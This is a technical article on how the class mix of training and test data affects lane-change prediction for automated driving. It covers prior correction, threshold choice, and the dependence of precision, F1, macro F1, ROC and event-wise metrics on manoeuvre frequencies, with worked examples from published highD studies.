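For comparison, the true manoeuvre labels scored −7.547, and the priors alone, without a classifier, scored −7.769. Both classifiers were good at telling manoeuvres apart, but their raw probabilities put far too much weight on lane changes and scored worse than the priors alone. For the neural network, multiplying these probabilities by the priors raised the geometric mean of the density at the true position by about a third.

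Reweighting also improved the forecasts of distance along the road for both classifiers, but a model without manoeuvre classes forecast this distance best. The researchers were surprised that the classes did not help, because they had expected left lane changes to go along with acceleration.

The integrated model performed about as well as reweighting. Its training data kept the natural class mix, so the model learned to compensate for the classifier's exaggerated probabilities. But this class mix becomes part of the model, which would probably need retraining for a place with a different mix. With explicit reweighting, a developer can replace the three priors with local ones.

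Two things limit the study as evidence for the correction. The priors came from the same recording campaign as the test data, so the result does not show what happens when the assumed priors are wrong. The scores are also averaged over cases that are mostly lane keeping. When a driver is about to change lanes, reweighting usually lowers the weight on the correct manoeuvre, so forecasts for actual lane changes may get worse even though the average forecast improves.

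### Does the training mix only move the threshold?

Williams argues that the class mix of the training data should not affect how well a classifier ranks test cases. A different training mix adds the same constant to the log-odds of every case, so their order stays the same. A developer can get the same decisions by moving the threshold. With two classes and prior odds of 1 to 31, a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability gives the same decisions as a threshold of about 0.97 on the output of a network trained on balanced data.

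Much of the evidence from medicine also shows that balancing the classes has little effect on ranking. Across Andersen and colleagues' data sets, balancing changed the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality, by a median of 0.01 or less. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a comparison of 1,566 models on four health databases in which over- and undersampling generally did not improve ranking but led to overestimated risks.

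With three classes, the argument applies to the odds between two of them but not to the probability of one class against the rest. Suppose the balanced outputs for one car are 0.50 for a left change and 0.50 for lane keeping. For a second car, they are 0.45 for a left change, 0.05 for lane keeping and 0.50 for a right change. Applying the overall priors reduces the left-change probability to 0.03 for the first car and 0.18 for the second, so the second car now ranks higher. Such cases should be unusual, since Wirthmüller and colleagues found that their classifiers very rarely confused left with right changes.

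A more serious exception arises when the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie give the example of an invented disease in which eating oatmeal raises the log-odds of illness from −4 to −1 for the tenth of the population with a family history, and lowers them from −5 to −10 for everyone else. A model with a single oatmeal effect cannot fit both groups. In the natural population, family history accounts for most of the risk, and the fitted effect is +1.4. When the sample has equal numbers of sick and healthy people, those without a family history have more influence on the fit, and the effect becomes −0.83. The two models rank oatmeal eaters in opposite ways, and changing the threshold cannot make them agree. A simple lane-change model could have the same problem if, say, a slow lorry ahead encourages lane changes when the next lane is free but has little effect when that lane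 is full.

Limited data can also change the ranking. In Andersen and colleagues' data on cardiovascular death, fewer than 200 of 5,636 people had died, so undersampling left fewer than 400 people to learn from, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.73 to 0.65. For low blood sugar in intensive care, with 3.7 million measurements, undersampling raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19.

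Balancing the classes sometimes helps when the amount of training data is fixed. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) varied the class mix for decision trees on 26 data sets, and a balanced mix was within the best range for ranking on 19. *Restoring balance* (2024) analyses a classifier simple enough to solve mathematically and finds that the best mix for ranking is not the balanced one. Adding a constant to every score cannot change the ranking, so the training mix must have affected what the classifier learned about the inputs.

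Large networks have a related problem with rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that fine-tuning all the parameters of a pretrained image model drew a rare class's training examples close together in the network's internal representation, while new examples of that class remained spread out. The representation of the class then differs between training and use, which violates the assumption behind the prior correction even if real-world conditions have not changed. Lane-change data carry a similar risk, because thousands of frames may come from only a few dozen manoeuvres. Developers can check for this problem by training one predictor on the natural class mix and another on a balanced mix, correcting the priors of both, and comparing them on lane changes from drivers and roads absent from both training sets.

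## How precision, recall and F1 depend on the class mix

The same predictor can score differently on test sets with different class mixes. Precision and F1 fall as a manoeuvre becomes rarer, while recall stays constant unless the threshold changes. A predictor can therefore have a much higher F1 on a balanced test set than on the road, and which of two predictors scores higher can depend on the class mix.

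### Two formulas

Suppose a test set has P cases with a cut-in (positives) and N cases without one (negatives), and let r = P / N. A predictor with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR makes, on average, TPR × P correct reports and FPR × N false ones. Precision is the correct share of these reports:

precision = TPR × P / (TPR × P + FPR × N)

Williams divides the top and bottom by P, so that the class mix enters only through r:

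precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r)

F1 equals twice the number of correct reports, divided by the number of reports plus the number of positives. Dividing by P again gives:

F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + FPR / r + 1)

The invented confusion matrix for left changes had a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.02, and 300 positives and 9,700 negatives. The formulas give a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.65, as the direct count did. If half the cases were left changes, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.88. If only 1.5% of cases were left changes, precision would be 0.38 and F1 would be 0.51.

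The precision formula is a form of Bayes' rule. The odds that a report is correct equal the prior odds, r, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR. If a rare manoeuvre becomes half as common while TPR and FPR stay the same, the odds that a report is correct also fall by about half.

Williams checked the precision formula on artificial data with a simple classifier. He measured precision at every level of recall on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for a test set with 500 positives. The predicted and measured curves agreed well. By design, the examples within each class had the same distribution in both test sets, which may not be true of data from real roads.

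### When a different predictor comes out ahead

A pure class-prior shift does not change the error rates within each class, so recall at a fixed threshold stays the same. The measured recall is noisier when there are fewer cut-ins.

F1 changes with the class mix, and this can reverse a comparison between two predictors. Suppose predictor A detects 95% of cut-ins with a false positive rate of 10%, while predictor B detects 75% with a false positive rate of 1%. A has the higher F1 when half of the cases are cut-ins, but B does when only 5% are.

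| Share of cut-ins | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 3% | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Predictor A has a higher F1 than predictor B only when cut-ins make up more than about 25% of cases. In 10,000 cases with 300 cut-ins, A misses 15 cut-ins and raises 970 false alarms, while B misses 75 and raises 97. Which predictor is safer depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, which F1 does not measure.

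Giving recall more weight does not remove the problem. The more general Fβ score counts recall more heavily when β is above 1, and Williams shows that it depends on r in a similar way:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TPR / (TPR + FPR / r + β²)

With β = 2, a common choice, A scores 0.94 and B 0.79 on the balanced set. With 3% cut-ins, A scores 0.58 and B 0.74, so the order still reverses. At that mix, A scores higher than B only if β is above about 3.3.

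### Choosing a threshold to maximise F1

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a validation set. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the probabilities are calibrated, this threshold is half the highest F1 the predictor can achieve.

F1 is twice the number of correct reports divided by the number of reports plus the number of real cut-ins. If a predictor reports one more case, which has a probability s of being a real cut-in, the numerator grows by 2s on average and the denominator grows by 1. This raises F1 only if s is greater than F1 / 2. At the best threshold, F1 is at its maximum, F\*, so the cut-off is F\* / 2.

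The threshold depends on the class mix because F\* does. In an invented example, a predictor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and their mean is 0 for cases without a cut-in and 3 for cut-ins.

| Share of cut-ins | Threshold on the score | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.46 (best for this mix) | 94% | 7.3% | 0.93 |
| 3% | 1.46 (unchanged) | 94% | 7.3% | 0.44 |
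| 3% | 2.48 (best for this mix) | 70% | 0.7% | 0.73 |

Recall stays at 94% when the mix shifts to rarer cut-ins, but it falls to 70% if the threshold is retuned for F1. The best thresholds are cut-in probabilities of 0.47 for the first mix and 0.37 for the rarer one, each half the F1 in its row. These probabilities already account for the prior in each mix. For the output of a network trained on balanced classes, the same shift would raise the best threshold from 0.47 to 0.95.

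Correcting the probabilities for a new prior can change recall. If a developer corrects them but keeps the decision threshold at 0.5, reporting a manoeuvre that is rarer under the new prior takes stronger evidence than before. Recall is constant only if the threshold on the uncorrected output stays the same.

Predictors A and B have almost the same error rates as this invented predictor would at two different thresholds. A difference in F1 between two papers may therefore come from the choice of threshold, even if the models separate the classes equally well.

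Under the half-F1 rule, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. The threshold also depends on the other cases in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. A predictor that maximises F1 reports this case if 0.1 is the highest probability in the set. It does not report the case if every other case in a large set has a probability of 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. The same cut-in probability could therefore trigger a report under a threshold tuned on quiet traffic but not under one tuned on busy traffic.

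A predictor that has learned nothing and assigns every case the overall frequency of cut-ins, b, gets its highest F1 by reporting every case as a cut-in. A developer who chose the threshold to maximise F1 would therefore have the car warn of cut-ins constantly. The resulting F1 is 2b / (1 + b), or about 0.06 when 3% of cases are cut-ins.

Some tuning rules do not depend on the class mix. One baseline used by Kılınç and colleagues reports a lane change when the vehicle's sideways speed exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class recalls, so a different class mix would have led them to the same threshold, apart from chance variation.

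*Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* oversampled lane changes, gave them more weight in the loss and adjusted the decision thresholds on each validation fold. On highD, these steps together raised recall by an average of 40% for left changes and 32% for right changes. The paper does not separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the other two steps.

### Averaging F1 over the classes

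With three manoeuvres, researchers usually calculate an F1 for each class against the other two and report the average, called macro F1. Each class counts for a third of the average, however rare it is. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro F1 still depends on the class mix, because each F1 contains a precision, and each precision depends on how common the other classes are. The average of the three recalls does not depend on the class mix.

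De Cristofaro and colleagues publish full confusion matrices for one of their transformer networks, so the effect of the class mix is easy to calculate. For lane changes up to three seconds ahead, their test set had 1,651 lane-keeping, 756 left-change and 958 right-change cases. The network classified 17 of the lane-keeping cases as left changes and 27 as right changes. It classified 28 left changes and 39 right changes as lane keeping, and never confused one direction with the other. The table keeps these error rates fixed and varies only the class mix.

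| Lane keeping : left : right | F1, left | F1, right | F1, lane keeping | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| About 2:1:1 (the actual test set) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 29:1:1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 80:1:1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The last row uses the class ratio that *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* gives for highD at a three-second horizon before resampling. At that ratio, about half of the predicted left changes and more than half of the predicted right changes would be false. Average recall is 0.97 in every row.

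The loss is greater at six seconds. The share of lane changes grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so the class ratio for highD should be about 40:1:1. The network's macro F1 would drop from 0.84 on the published test set to 0.54.

These recalculated scores are rough. The false positive rate for left changes is estimated from only 17 errors, and the calculation multiplies that rate by 80. Chance alone could easily have produced 10 errors instead, which would give left changes an F1 of 0.79 at 80:1:1. With 27 errors, the F1 would be 0.59. The scores also apply to a network that is trained on balanced data and reports its most probable class without correction. Correcting its probabilities for the class frequencies on the road would remove many false reports but lower recall somewhat, and would probably raise F1.

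Lane keeping contributes little to differences in macro F1. At 80:1:1, a predictor that always reported lane keeping would have an F1 of 0.99 for that class, slightly higher than the transformer's. Lipton and colleagues argue that macro F1 therefore gives extra weight to rare classes, whose scores can range from zero to one.

Macro F1 also has more than one formula. Most papers average the F1 scores of the classes, but some average precision and recall across classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz cites a proof that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. For the transformer at 80:1:1, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.78.

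### The class mix behind published F1 scores

Recent papers on highD report macro F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher for predictions up to three seconds ahead, but their test sets differ widely. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a balanced test set with 50,000 samples of each manoeuvre. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) tests on 12 of the dataset's 60 recordings and does not state how many samples of each class these contain. The latter paper calls macro F1 suitable for imbalanced classes because the metric weights the classes equally, reasoning that Opitz criticises.

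| Paper | Test-set mix (lane keeping : left : right) | Time before the lane change | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | About 2:1:1 | Up to 3 s | 0.97 |
| Manzour and colleagues | 1:1:1 | Between 2 and 3 s | 0.95 |
| *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | About 80:1:1 (inferred) | 3 s horizon | 0.88 |
| Shi and colleagues | Probably the same | 3 s horizon | 0.89 |
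| Byun and Kong | Not stated | 3 s | 0.88 |

The class mix in the third row can be inferred from the scores. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports that its best model had an accuracy of 99.8% at a one-second horizon, with F1 scores of 0.90 for left changes and 0.91 for right changes. An F1 of 0.90 means about 0.22 errors, counting both false reports and misses, for every correct report. If each direction made up 3.2% of the test cases, as in the resampled training data (29:1:1), errors at this rate would lower accuracy to about 98.8%. An accuracy of 99.8% requires lane changes to be much rarer, at roughly 200:1:1. The same calculation for the three-second horizon gives about 77:1:1. Both results are close to the original ratios of 250:1:1 and 80:1:1, so the researchers apparently did not resample the test set.

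De Cristofaro and colleagues' score of 0.97 therefore does not show that their network is better than the model in the third row, which scored 0.88. At 80:1:1, the network would score about 0.75. That does not show that the network is worse either, because the third-row model's thresholds were adjusted for imbalanced data, and the two papers differ in how they define the start of a lane change and divide the recordings.

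The class mix can change even between scores in the same paper. In *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, the F1 for left changes on highD fell from 0.90 at one second to 0.80 at three. Lane changes were also about three times as common in the three-second test data, which on its own would have raised F1. If precision and recall were equal at one second, the model's F1 at one second would have been 0.93 with the three-second mix. The published drop of 0.10 therefore understates how much harder the task became.

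The paper's comparison of two datasets has a similar bias. At one second, the F1 for left lane changes was 0.90 on highD and 0.85 on exiD. But lane changes are far more common in exiD, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. If they had been as rare as in highD, the exiD score would have been even lower, so the scores probably understate how much harder exiD is.

The third and fourth rows are probably comparable. Shi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, report a gain of 7.1 percentage points over a simpler model on exiD at three seconds. That is exactly the difference between their score of 0.853 and the earlier paper's 0.782, which suggests that both papers used the same test data. On highD, the gain at three seconds was only about one point.

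The class mixes in the first two rows are similar enough to compare, since the transformer's macro F1 hardly changes between 2:1:1 and 1:1:1, but the time windows differ. De Cristofaro and colleagues include the last two seconds before the crossing, when a lane change is easiest to recognise, while Manzour and colleagues' score covers only the third second. It is also unclear which lane-keeping samples belong in a score for a single second, because a vehicle that keeps its lane has no crossing to count back from. If the lane-change samples are spread evenly over five seconds, each second contains about 10,000 left and 10,000 right changes. Comparing them with all 50,000 lane-keeping samples would make the mix 5:1:1 rather than 1:1:1.

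Manzour and colleagues also compare their F1 scores with those of five earlier systems tested on highD. Their table separates scores for fixed times from scores for intervals, but doesn't give the class mixes. One of the systems, *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), is a large language model fine-tuned on written descriptions of traffic scenes. The table lists its F1 as 98.1% between two and three seconds before the crossing, against 95.4% for Manzour and colleagues' own model. A moderate difference in the test mix could produce a gap this large. Changing the mix from 2:1:1 to 10:1:1, for example, would lower the macro F1 of De Cristofaro and colleagues' transformer by nearly three points.

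Byun and Kong's comparison depends on even smaller differences. Averaged over two and three seconds, their method has a macro F1 of 0.9185, and the method from *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* has 0.9162. But they list the older method at 0.980 for one second, whereas the original paper reports 0.936. They may have retrained it and tested it on their own recordings, although they do not say so. If so, the comparison is fair for their test mix, and the change from 0.936 to 0.980 shows how much a score can depend on the test set and the training run. If they took the figures from elsewhere, the 0.002 lead is not evidence that their method is better.

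The formulas cannot correct for some differences between test sets. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, predict the manoeuvres of up to six vehicles in a scene at once, using highD and the American NGSIM recordings. They sample scenes with a lane change every 0.5 seconds and lane-keeping scenes every 3 seconds, so lane changes are overrepresented. Most vehicles in a lane-change scene still keep their lane. If one of six changes lanes, always predicting lane keeping gives an accuracy of 83%, and the reported accuracies of 90% and 91% on the two NGSIM highways would be only about 7 and 8 percentage points higher.

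Asamoah and colleagues also take their lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change by the vehicle at the centre of the scene. This excludes many of the moments easiest to mistake for the start of a lane change. For example, a scene in which a driver drifts towards the line six seconds before crossing it is left out if it would run into the excluded period. The false positive rate measured on such data is probably lower than it would be in ordinary traffic.

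## Metrics that fix the class mix or leave it out

A comparison between two predictors is fairer if the class mix of the test set cannot affect it. Researchers can recalculate precision for one agreed mix or use only error rates measured within each class. Some of these metrics give little weight to false alarms, and a few still depend on the class mix in less obvious ways.

### Precision at a reference mix

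In the precision formula, the class mix appears only as r, the ratio of positives to negatives in the test set. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, replace it with a fixed reference ratio, r₀:

reference-mix precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r₀)

This is equivalent to multiplying the number of false positives by r / r₀ and then calculating precision as usual. Combining the result with ordinary recall gives an F1 for the reference mix. Siblini and colleagues call these metrics "calibrated", in a sense unrelated to probability calibration.

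They started with a fraud detector whose precision-recall score fell over time. The share of fraudulent transactions also fell, so the score did not show whether the detector had become worse at recognising fraud. In a simulation, they reduced the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% while keeping the distribution within each class the same. The ordinary scores dropped sharply, while the reference-mix versions barely changed. An older approach is to discard test cases at random until the set has the desired mix. On card transactions with 0.17% fraud, the reference-mix formula gave nearly the same values as the average of 1,000 of these random samples.

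Augustin, Hofmann and Konigorski (2019), in *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories*, calculate precision for the special case r₀ = 1, as TPR / (TPR + FPR). They compare a vehicle's recent movement with typical lane-change paths and classify it with a set of decision trees. Their best classifier had a recall of 0.89 and a balanced precision of 0.96 for left changes. They describe precision as the likelihood that a predicted lane change will happen, but this formula gives that likelihood only if left changes are as common as all other cases combined. The two scores imply a false positive rate of about 3.7%, so precision would be about 0.43 if 3% of cases were left changes.

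A shared reference mix makes scores comparable, but the choice of mix can decide which predictor scores higher. Predictor A from the previous section (95% recall, 10% false-positive rate) has a higher F1 than predictor B (75% and 1%) when cut-ins make up 50% of the reference mix, but a lower F1 when they make up 3%. Siblini and colleagues therefore prefer a ratio that suits the task.

### Precision gain and recall gain

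A predictor that reports every case as a cut-in has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of cut-ins. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, use this predictor as a baseline. They rescale precision and recall so that a value equal to the share of positives becomes 0 and a value of 1 stays at 1. Expressed as error rates, their formulas become:

precision gain = 1 − FPR / TPR

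recall gain = 1 − r × (1 − TPR) / TPR

The class mix cancels out of precision gain but not recall gain, so their average, a rescaled F1, also depends on the mix.

After the rescaling, the always-report baseline has a precision gain of 0 on every test set, and researchers can average gains over several test folds. Flach and Kull consider it a mistake to average ordinary F1 scores this way. For the prototype-trajectory classifier, the precision gain for left changes is 0.96 at any class mix.

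Recall gain is less useful for rare manoeuvres because it separates predictors less clearly. On a balanced test set, predictor A has a recall gain of 0.95 and predictor B has 0.67. When cut-ins make up only 3% of the test set, the values are 0.998 and 0.990, even though B still misses five times as many cut-ins as A. Siblini and colleagues found the area under the precision-recall-gain curve hardly usable when positives are extremely rare.

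### ROC curves and balanced accuracy

An ROC curve shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. With two classes, neither rate depends on the class mix, so the curve does not either. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Balanced accuracy uses only the predictor's actual decisions:

balanced accuracy = (recall for lane keeping + recall for left changes + recall for right changes) / 3

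Wirthmüller and colleagues report that their random forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.978 for left lane changes, 0.968 for right lane changes and 0.925 for lane keeping.

With three manoeuvres, the ROC curve for left lane changes treats lane keeping and right changes as one negative class, so the area under the curve depends on the ratio between them. This area is the average of the areas for left changes against each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is. In Wirthmüller and colleagues' balanced test set, half of the negatives were right changes, which are easy to tell from left changes. On the road, about 97% of the negatives would be lane keeping. If the classifier separated left from right changes perfectly, an area of 0.978 on the test set would correspond to about 0.957 on the road. Balanced accuracy does not depend on this ratio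 because it never pools classes.

Siblini and colleagues object that the ROC area gives false positives too little importance when positives are rare. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of negatives, which is so large that even a troublesome number of false alarms gives a low rate. If 3% of cases are cut-ins, a false positive rate above 3.1% produces more false alarms than there are cut-ins. Never reporting a cut-in would then be better, if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm. But the area covers false positive rates up to 100%, so most of it comes from thresholds that nobody should use. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the useful range extends to about 31%.

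Balanced accuracy can also barely change when a model's lane-change predictions become much less reliable. One of Kılınç and colleagues' models recognised 98.3% of lane-keeping cases, 94.4% of left changes and 90.8% of right changes, for a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. On a road where 94% of cases are lane keeping, about 78% of its lane-change predictions would be correct, ignoring confusions between left and right. If it made twice as many errors on lane keeping, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, to 93.9%, but the share of correct lane-change predictions would drop to 63%.

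Flach and Kull make a more general criticism of accuracy scores that reweight the classes. Giving less weight to the common class reduces the credit for correct negatives, as intended, but it also reduces the penalty for false positives. At a mix of 94:3:3, balanced accuracy treats about 31 lane-keeping errors as equivalent to one missed left change. This ratio may be reasonable for a car, but it is set by the class frequencies rather than by a judgement about safety.

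### Recall under a limit on false positives

Another option is to set a maximum false positive rate, α, and report the highest recall the predictor can reach without exceeding it. Because the limit is the same for every predictor, a difference in recall cannot come from one developer choosing a stricter threshold. This metric does not measure performance at other thresholds or the accuracy of the probabilities.

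Wirthmüller and colleagues used a limit of 1% to compare how early their classifiers detected lane changes. On average, the random forest first detected a left change 3.8 seconds before the crossing, and its output stayed correct from 3.1 seconds before it. For the best naive Bayes classifier, a simpler probabilistic model, these times were 3.3 and 2.4 seconds. The averages would probably be longer without the evaluation's five-second maximum.

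Pooling the negatives also affects the false-positive rate. If nearly all the false positives for left changes came from lane keeping, a false-positive rate of 1% on the balanced test set would become almost 2% on the road. With 80% recall and a 3% share of left changes, precision would then be 0.56, compared with 0.71 if the rate stayed at 1%.

Limiting only the error rate on lane-keeping cases avoids this problem. Augustin and colleagues tuned all their classifiers to misclassify 11% of lane-keeping cases. At that setting, recall for left lane changes ranged from 0.82 for the simplest classifier to 0.89 for the best. The comparison is fair, but 11% is a high limit. On a road with 94% lane keeping, false lane-change reports would outnumber correct ones by about two to one.

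Choosing a sensible limit on the false positive rate (FPR) requires some knowledge of the class mix. For at least half of the positive predictions to be correct, FPR must be no higher than r × TPR, where r is the ratio of positive to negative cases and TPR is recall. At 80% recall, FPR can be at most about 2.5% when 3% of cases are positive, but only 0.8% when 1% are.

### Cost averaged over a range of mixes

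If the developer can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the error rates can be turned into an expected cost per case. With π as the share of cut-ins:

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

The expected cost depends on π, which may be uncertain or vary from road to road. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, address the same problem for medical models, where the share of patients with a disease differs between hospitals. They set lower and upper bounds on that share and average the model's performance over the range, uniformly in log-odds because the share can vary by orders of magnitude. They measure performance by net benefit, which rewards correct decisions instead of penalising errors. At any given class mix, net benefit ranks models in the same order as expected cost.

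The table applies this idea to predictors A and B when cut-ins make up 1% to 10% of cases, assuming that both predictors keep their thresholds fixed and that a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. Errors are totalled per 10,000 cases, in units of one false alarm.

| Share of cut-ins | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,040 | 349 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 2,590 |
| Average over the range | 1,159 | 1,090 |

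A's cost is three times B's at one end of the range and about half of B's at the other. The averages are almost equal, so a developer who saw only those might conclude that the choice hardly matters. The result also depends on the cost ratio, and A has the lower average cost if the cost of a miss is more than about 11 times that of a false alarm.

Flores and colleagues vary the threshold with the class mix. For each mix, they first correct the model's probabilities for the new prior and then apply a cut-off based on the costs. Their score therefore measures how well a predictor would do if it were given the local class mix, and it penalises inaccurate probabilities in the range that affects decisions. The ROC area does not penalise such inaccuracies. In their example, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care had a higher ROC area for African American patients than for white patients,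 although its probabilities were much less accurate for the African American patients. They caution that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

The ROC area of a calibrated model is a kind of average accuracy over different class mixes. But the model's own scores determine which mixes count most, so two models tested on the same data can have different weightings. If the range of class mixes is instead set by explicit bounds, everyone can see it and dispute it.

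### Counting manoeuvres instead of time steps

All the metrics so far can be calculated from individual time steps, but a car reacts to a warning as a whole. A predictor with a false positive rate of 2% over 100 seconds of lane keeping, recorded at 25 frames a second, produces 50 false frames. These could form one two-second warning or 50 separate single-frame warnings, which would affect the brakes differently even though the false positive rate is the same.

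Scheel, Nagaraja and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction*, argue that the controller usually responds to the first warning, and that an interrupted warning leads to uncomfortable stop-and-go driving. They therefore treat each labelled manoeuvre as one event and measure:

- delay, the time from the labelled start of the manoeuvre to the first correct prediction
- overlap, the share of the manoeuvre that the earliest correct prediction covers
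- frequency, the number of separate predictions per actual event, which for lane keeping indicates repeated false alarms
- misses, the lane changes that the predictor never reports

Their results on the American NGSIM recordings show how far these measures can differ from frame counts. A random forest labelled only 74% of left-change frames correctly, but it completely missed just 0.3% of the left changes, and its average delay was 0.23 seconds. It labelled 94% of lane-keeping frames correctly, but it made 7.2 separate predictions per stretch of lane keeping.

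On recordings from production cars, the random forest mislabelled 11% of lane-keeping frames and a naive Bayes classifier 23%. Both made about 3.5 predictions per stretch, so halving the number of mislabelled frames did not reduce the number of interruptions.

Delay depends on where the label begins. For the NGSIM data, Scheel and colleagues labelled every lane change as starting three seconds before the crossing. For the production-car data, people marked the start by hand. When three people labelled the same recordings, they agreed on almost all the lane changes but not always on when each one began.

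Kılınç and colleagues add related measures, including the flip-rate, which is the share of pairs of successive frames in which the predicted class changes. Their filter, which combines evidence over time, had a flip-rate about a third lower than that of a similar model that took several past frames as input, at about the same accuracy.

An average warning time can be misleading because it includes only the lane changes that the predictor detects. A predictor that misses all the difficult ones may have a longer average than one that catches them late. Kılınç and colleagues therefore also report recall at a required lead time, which is the share of all lane changes that the predictor reports at least d seconds before the crossing. A missed lane change counts as a failure at every d. When the predictor also had to keep reporting the lane change until the crossing, the filtered model had the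 highest recall for lead times of up to about three seconds.

How common lane changes are does not affect misses and delays, as long as the lane changes themselves look the same, but it does affect repeated false alarms. If lane changes become half as frequent, stretches of lane keeping become about twice as long, so the number of false alarms per stretch roughly doubles even if there are no more of them per hour.

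Recording length has a similar effect. Kılınç and colleagues set their threshold so that 5% of lane-keeping tracks contain a false alarm, and highD tracks last about 15 seconds on average. If false alarms occur independently, about 19% of one-minute tracks would contain at least one at the same threshold. Precision still depends on the class mix when whole events are counted, because the number of real lane changes affects what share of the warnings is correct.

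### Scores for trajectory predictors

Researchers often evaluate predictors that output paths by the average distance between predicted and actual positions. This average depends on the class mix, because each manoeuvre contributes in proportion to its frequency. Medians can be just as misleading. Wirthmüller and colleagues' position forecasts had an overall median sideways error of 0.20 m after five seconds. The median was 0.19 m for lane keeping alone, but 1.25 m for left lane changes and 1.80 m for right lane changes.

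Schmidt and colleagues also argue for separate scores. They evaluated several trajectory predictors on each manoeuvre in the Argoverse and Waymo data and found larger errors for more complex manoeuvres. Lane changes to the right were easier to predict than changes to the left, the opposite of Wirthmüller and colleagues' result. Both groups explain their result by drivers leaving the road at exits, which Schmidt and colleagues consider a predictable reason to change lanes and Wirthmüller and colleagues consider hard to foresee. Their roads and inputs differ, so both explanations could be correct.

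Ettinger and colleagues calculate the main score of the Waymo motion benchmark separately for eight groups of vehicles, then average the results. They group vehicles by the shape of the path each one took: stationary, straight, straight with a drift to the left or right, left or right turn, and left or right U-turn. Within each group, they rank the predicted paths by confidence and calculate the average precision over all levels of recall. A predicted path counts as correct if it ends close enough to the vehicle's true position, and each vehicle can have only one correct path.

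Every group has the same weight, however few vehicles it contains. If half of the vehicles drove straight and 0.5% made a left U-turn, each U-turn would count 100 times as much as each straight path. Changing how common each group is would not affect the score, provided the paths within each group stayed the same. Lane changes have no group of their own, so a change in their frequency could still alter the mix within a group.

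The word "precision" can be misleading here, because the metric groups forecasts by the actual path. If a predictor confidently forecasts a left turn for a car that drives straight on, the error lowers the score for straight paths, not for left turns. A developer therefore cannot use the left-turn score to find the share of left-turn forecasts that are correct. Measuring that share would require grouping forecasts by their predicted shape, and the result would again depend on the class mix.

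### Error rates that let readers calculate the rest

A paper can serve most of these purposes by publishing the predictor's error rates for each class and the range of class mixes in which its authors expect it to work. For the invented left-change predictor with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, precision rises from 0.29 to 0.82 and F1 from 0.42 to 0.81 as the share of left changes rises from 1% to 10%. Readers can substitute the class mix of another road, and those who know the cost of each error can calculate the expected cost.

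F1 and the class mix are not enough to calculate recall and the false positive rate. With 3% left changes, this predictor has an F1 of about 0.65, but so does one with 60% recall and a 0.7% false positive rate, which misses twice as many lane changes.

For three manoeuvres, the paper should give the full confusion matrix as counts, so that readers can separate lane-keeping errors from confusions between left and right. The counts also show how uncertain a recalculated precision is, since it may depend on only a few false positives. One matrix covers only one threshold, so authors who expect users to adjust the threshold need to publish several matrices or the scores themselves. They should also report event-wise results separately, because readers cannot reconstruct warnings from frame totals.

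The table assumes that each manoeuvre looks the same in every data set. If it does not, the error rates can change, and any of these metrics can change with them.

| Metric | Does it change with the class mix? | Information needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and F1 | Yes | Decisions and labels | How reliable are reports at the mix of this test set? |
| Reference-mix precision | No, once the reference is fixed | Error rates and a reference mix | How reliable would reports be at an agreed mix? |
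| Precision gain | No | Error rates | How low is the false positive rate relative to recall? |
| Recall gain | Yes | Error rates and the test mix | How few positives does the predictor miss, relative to the always-report baseline? |
| Area under the ROC curve | No with two classes; slightly with pooled classes | Scores for all cases | How well does the predictor rank positives above negatives? |
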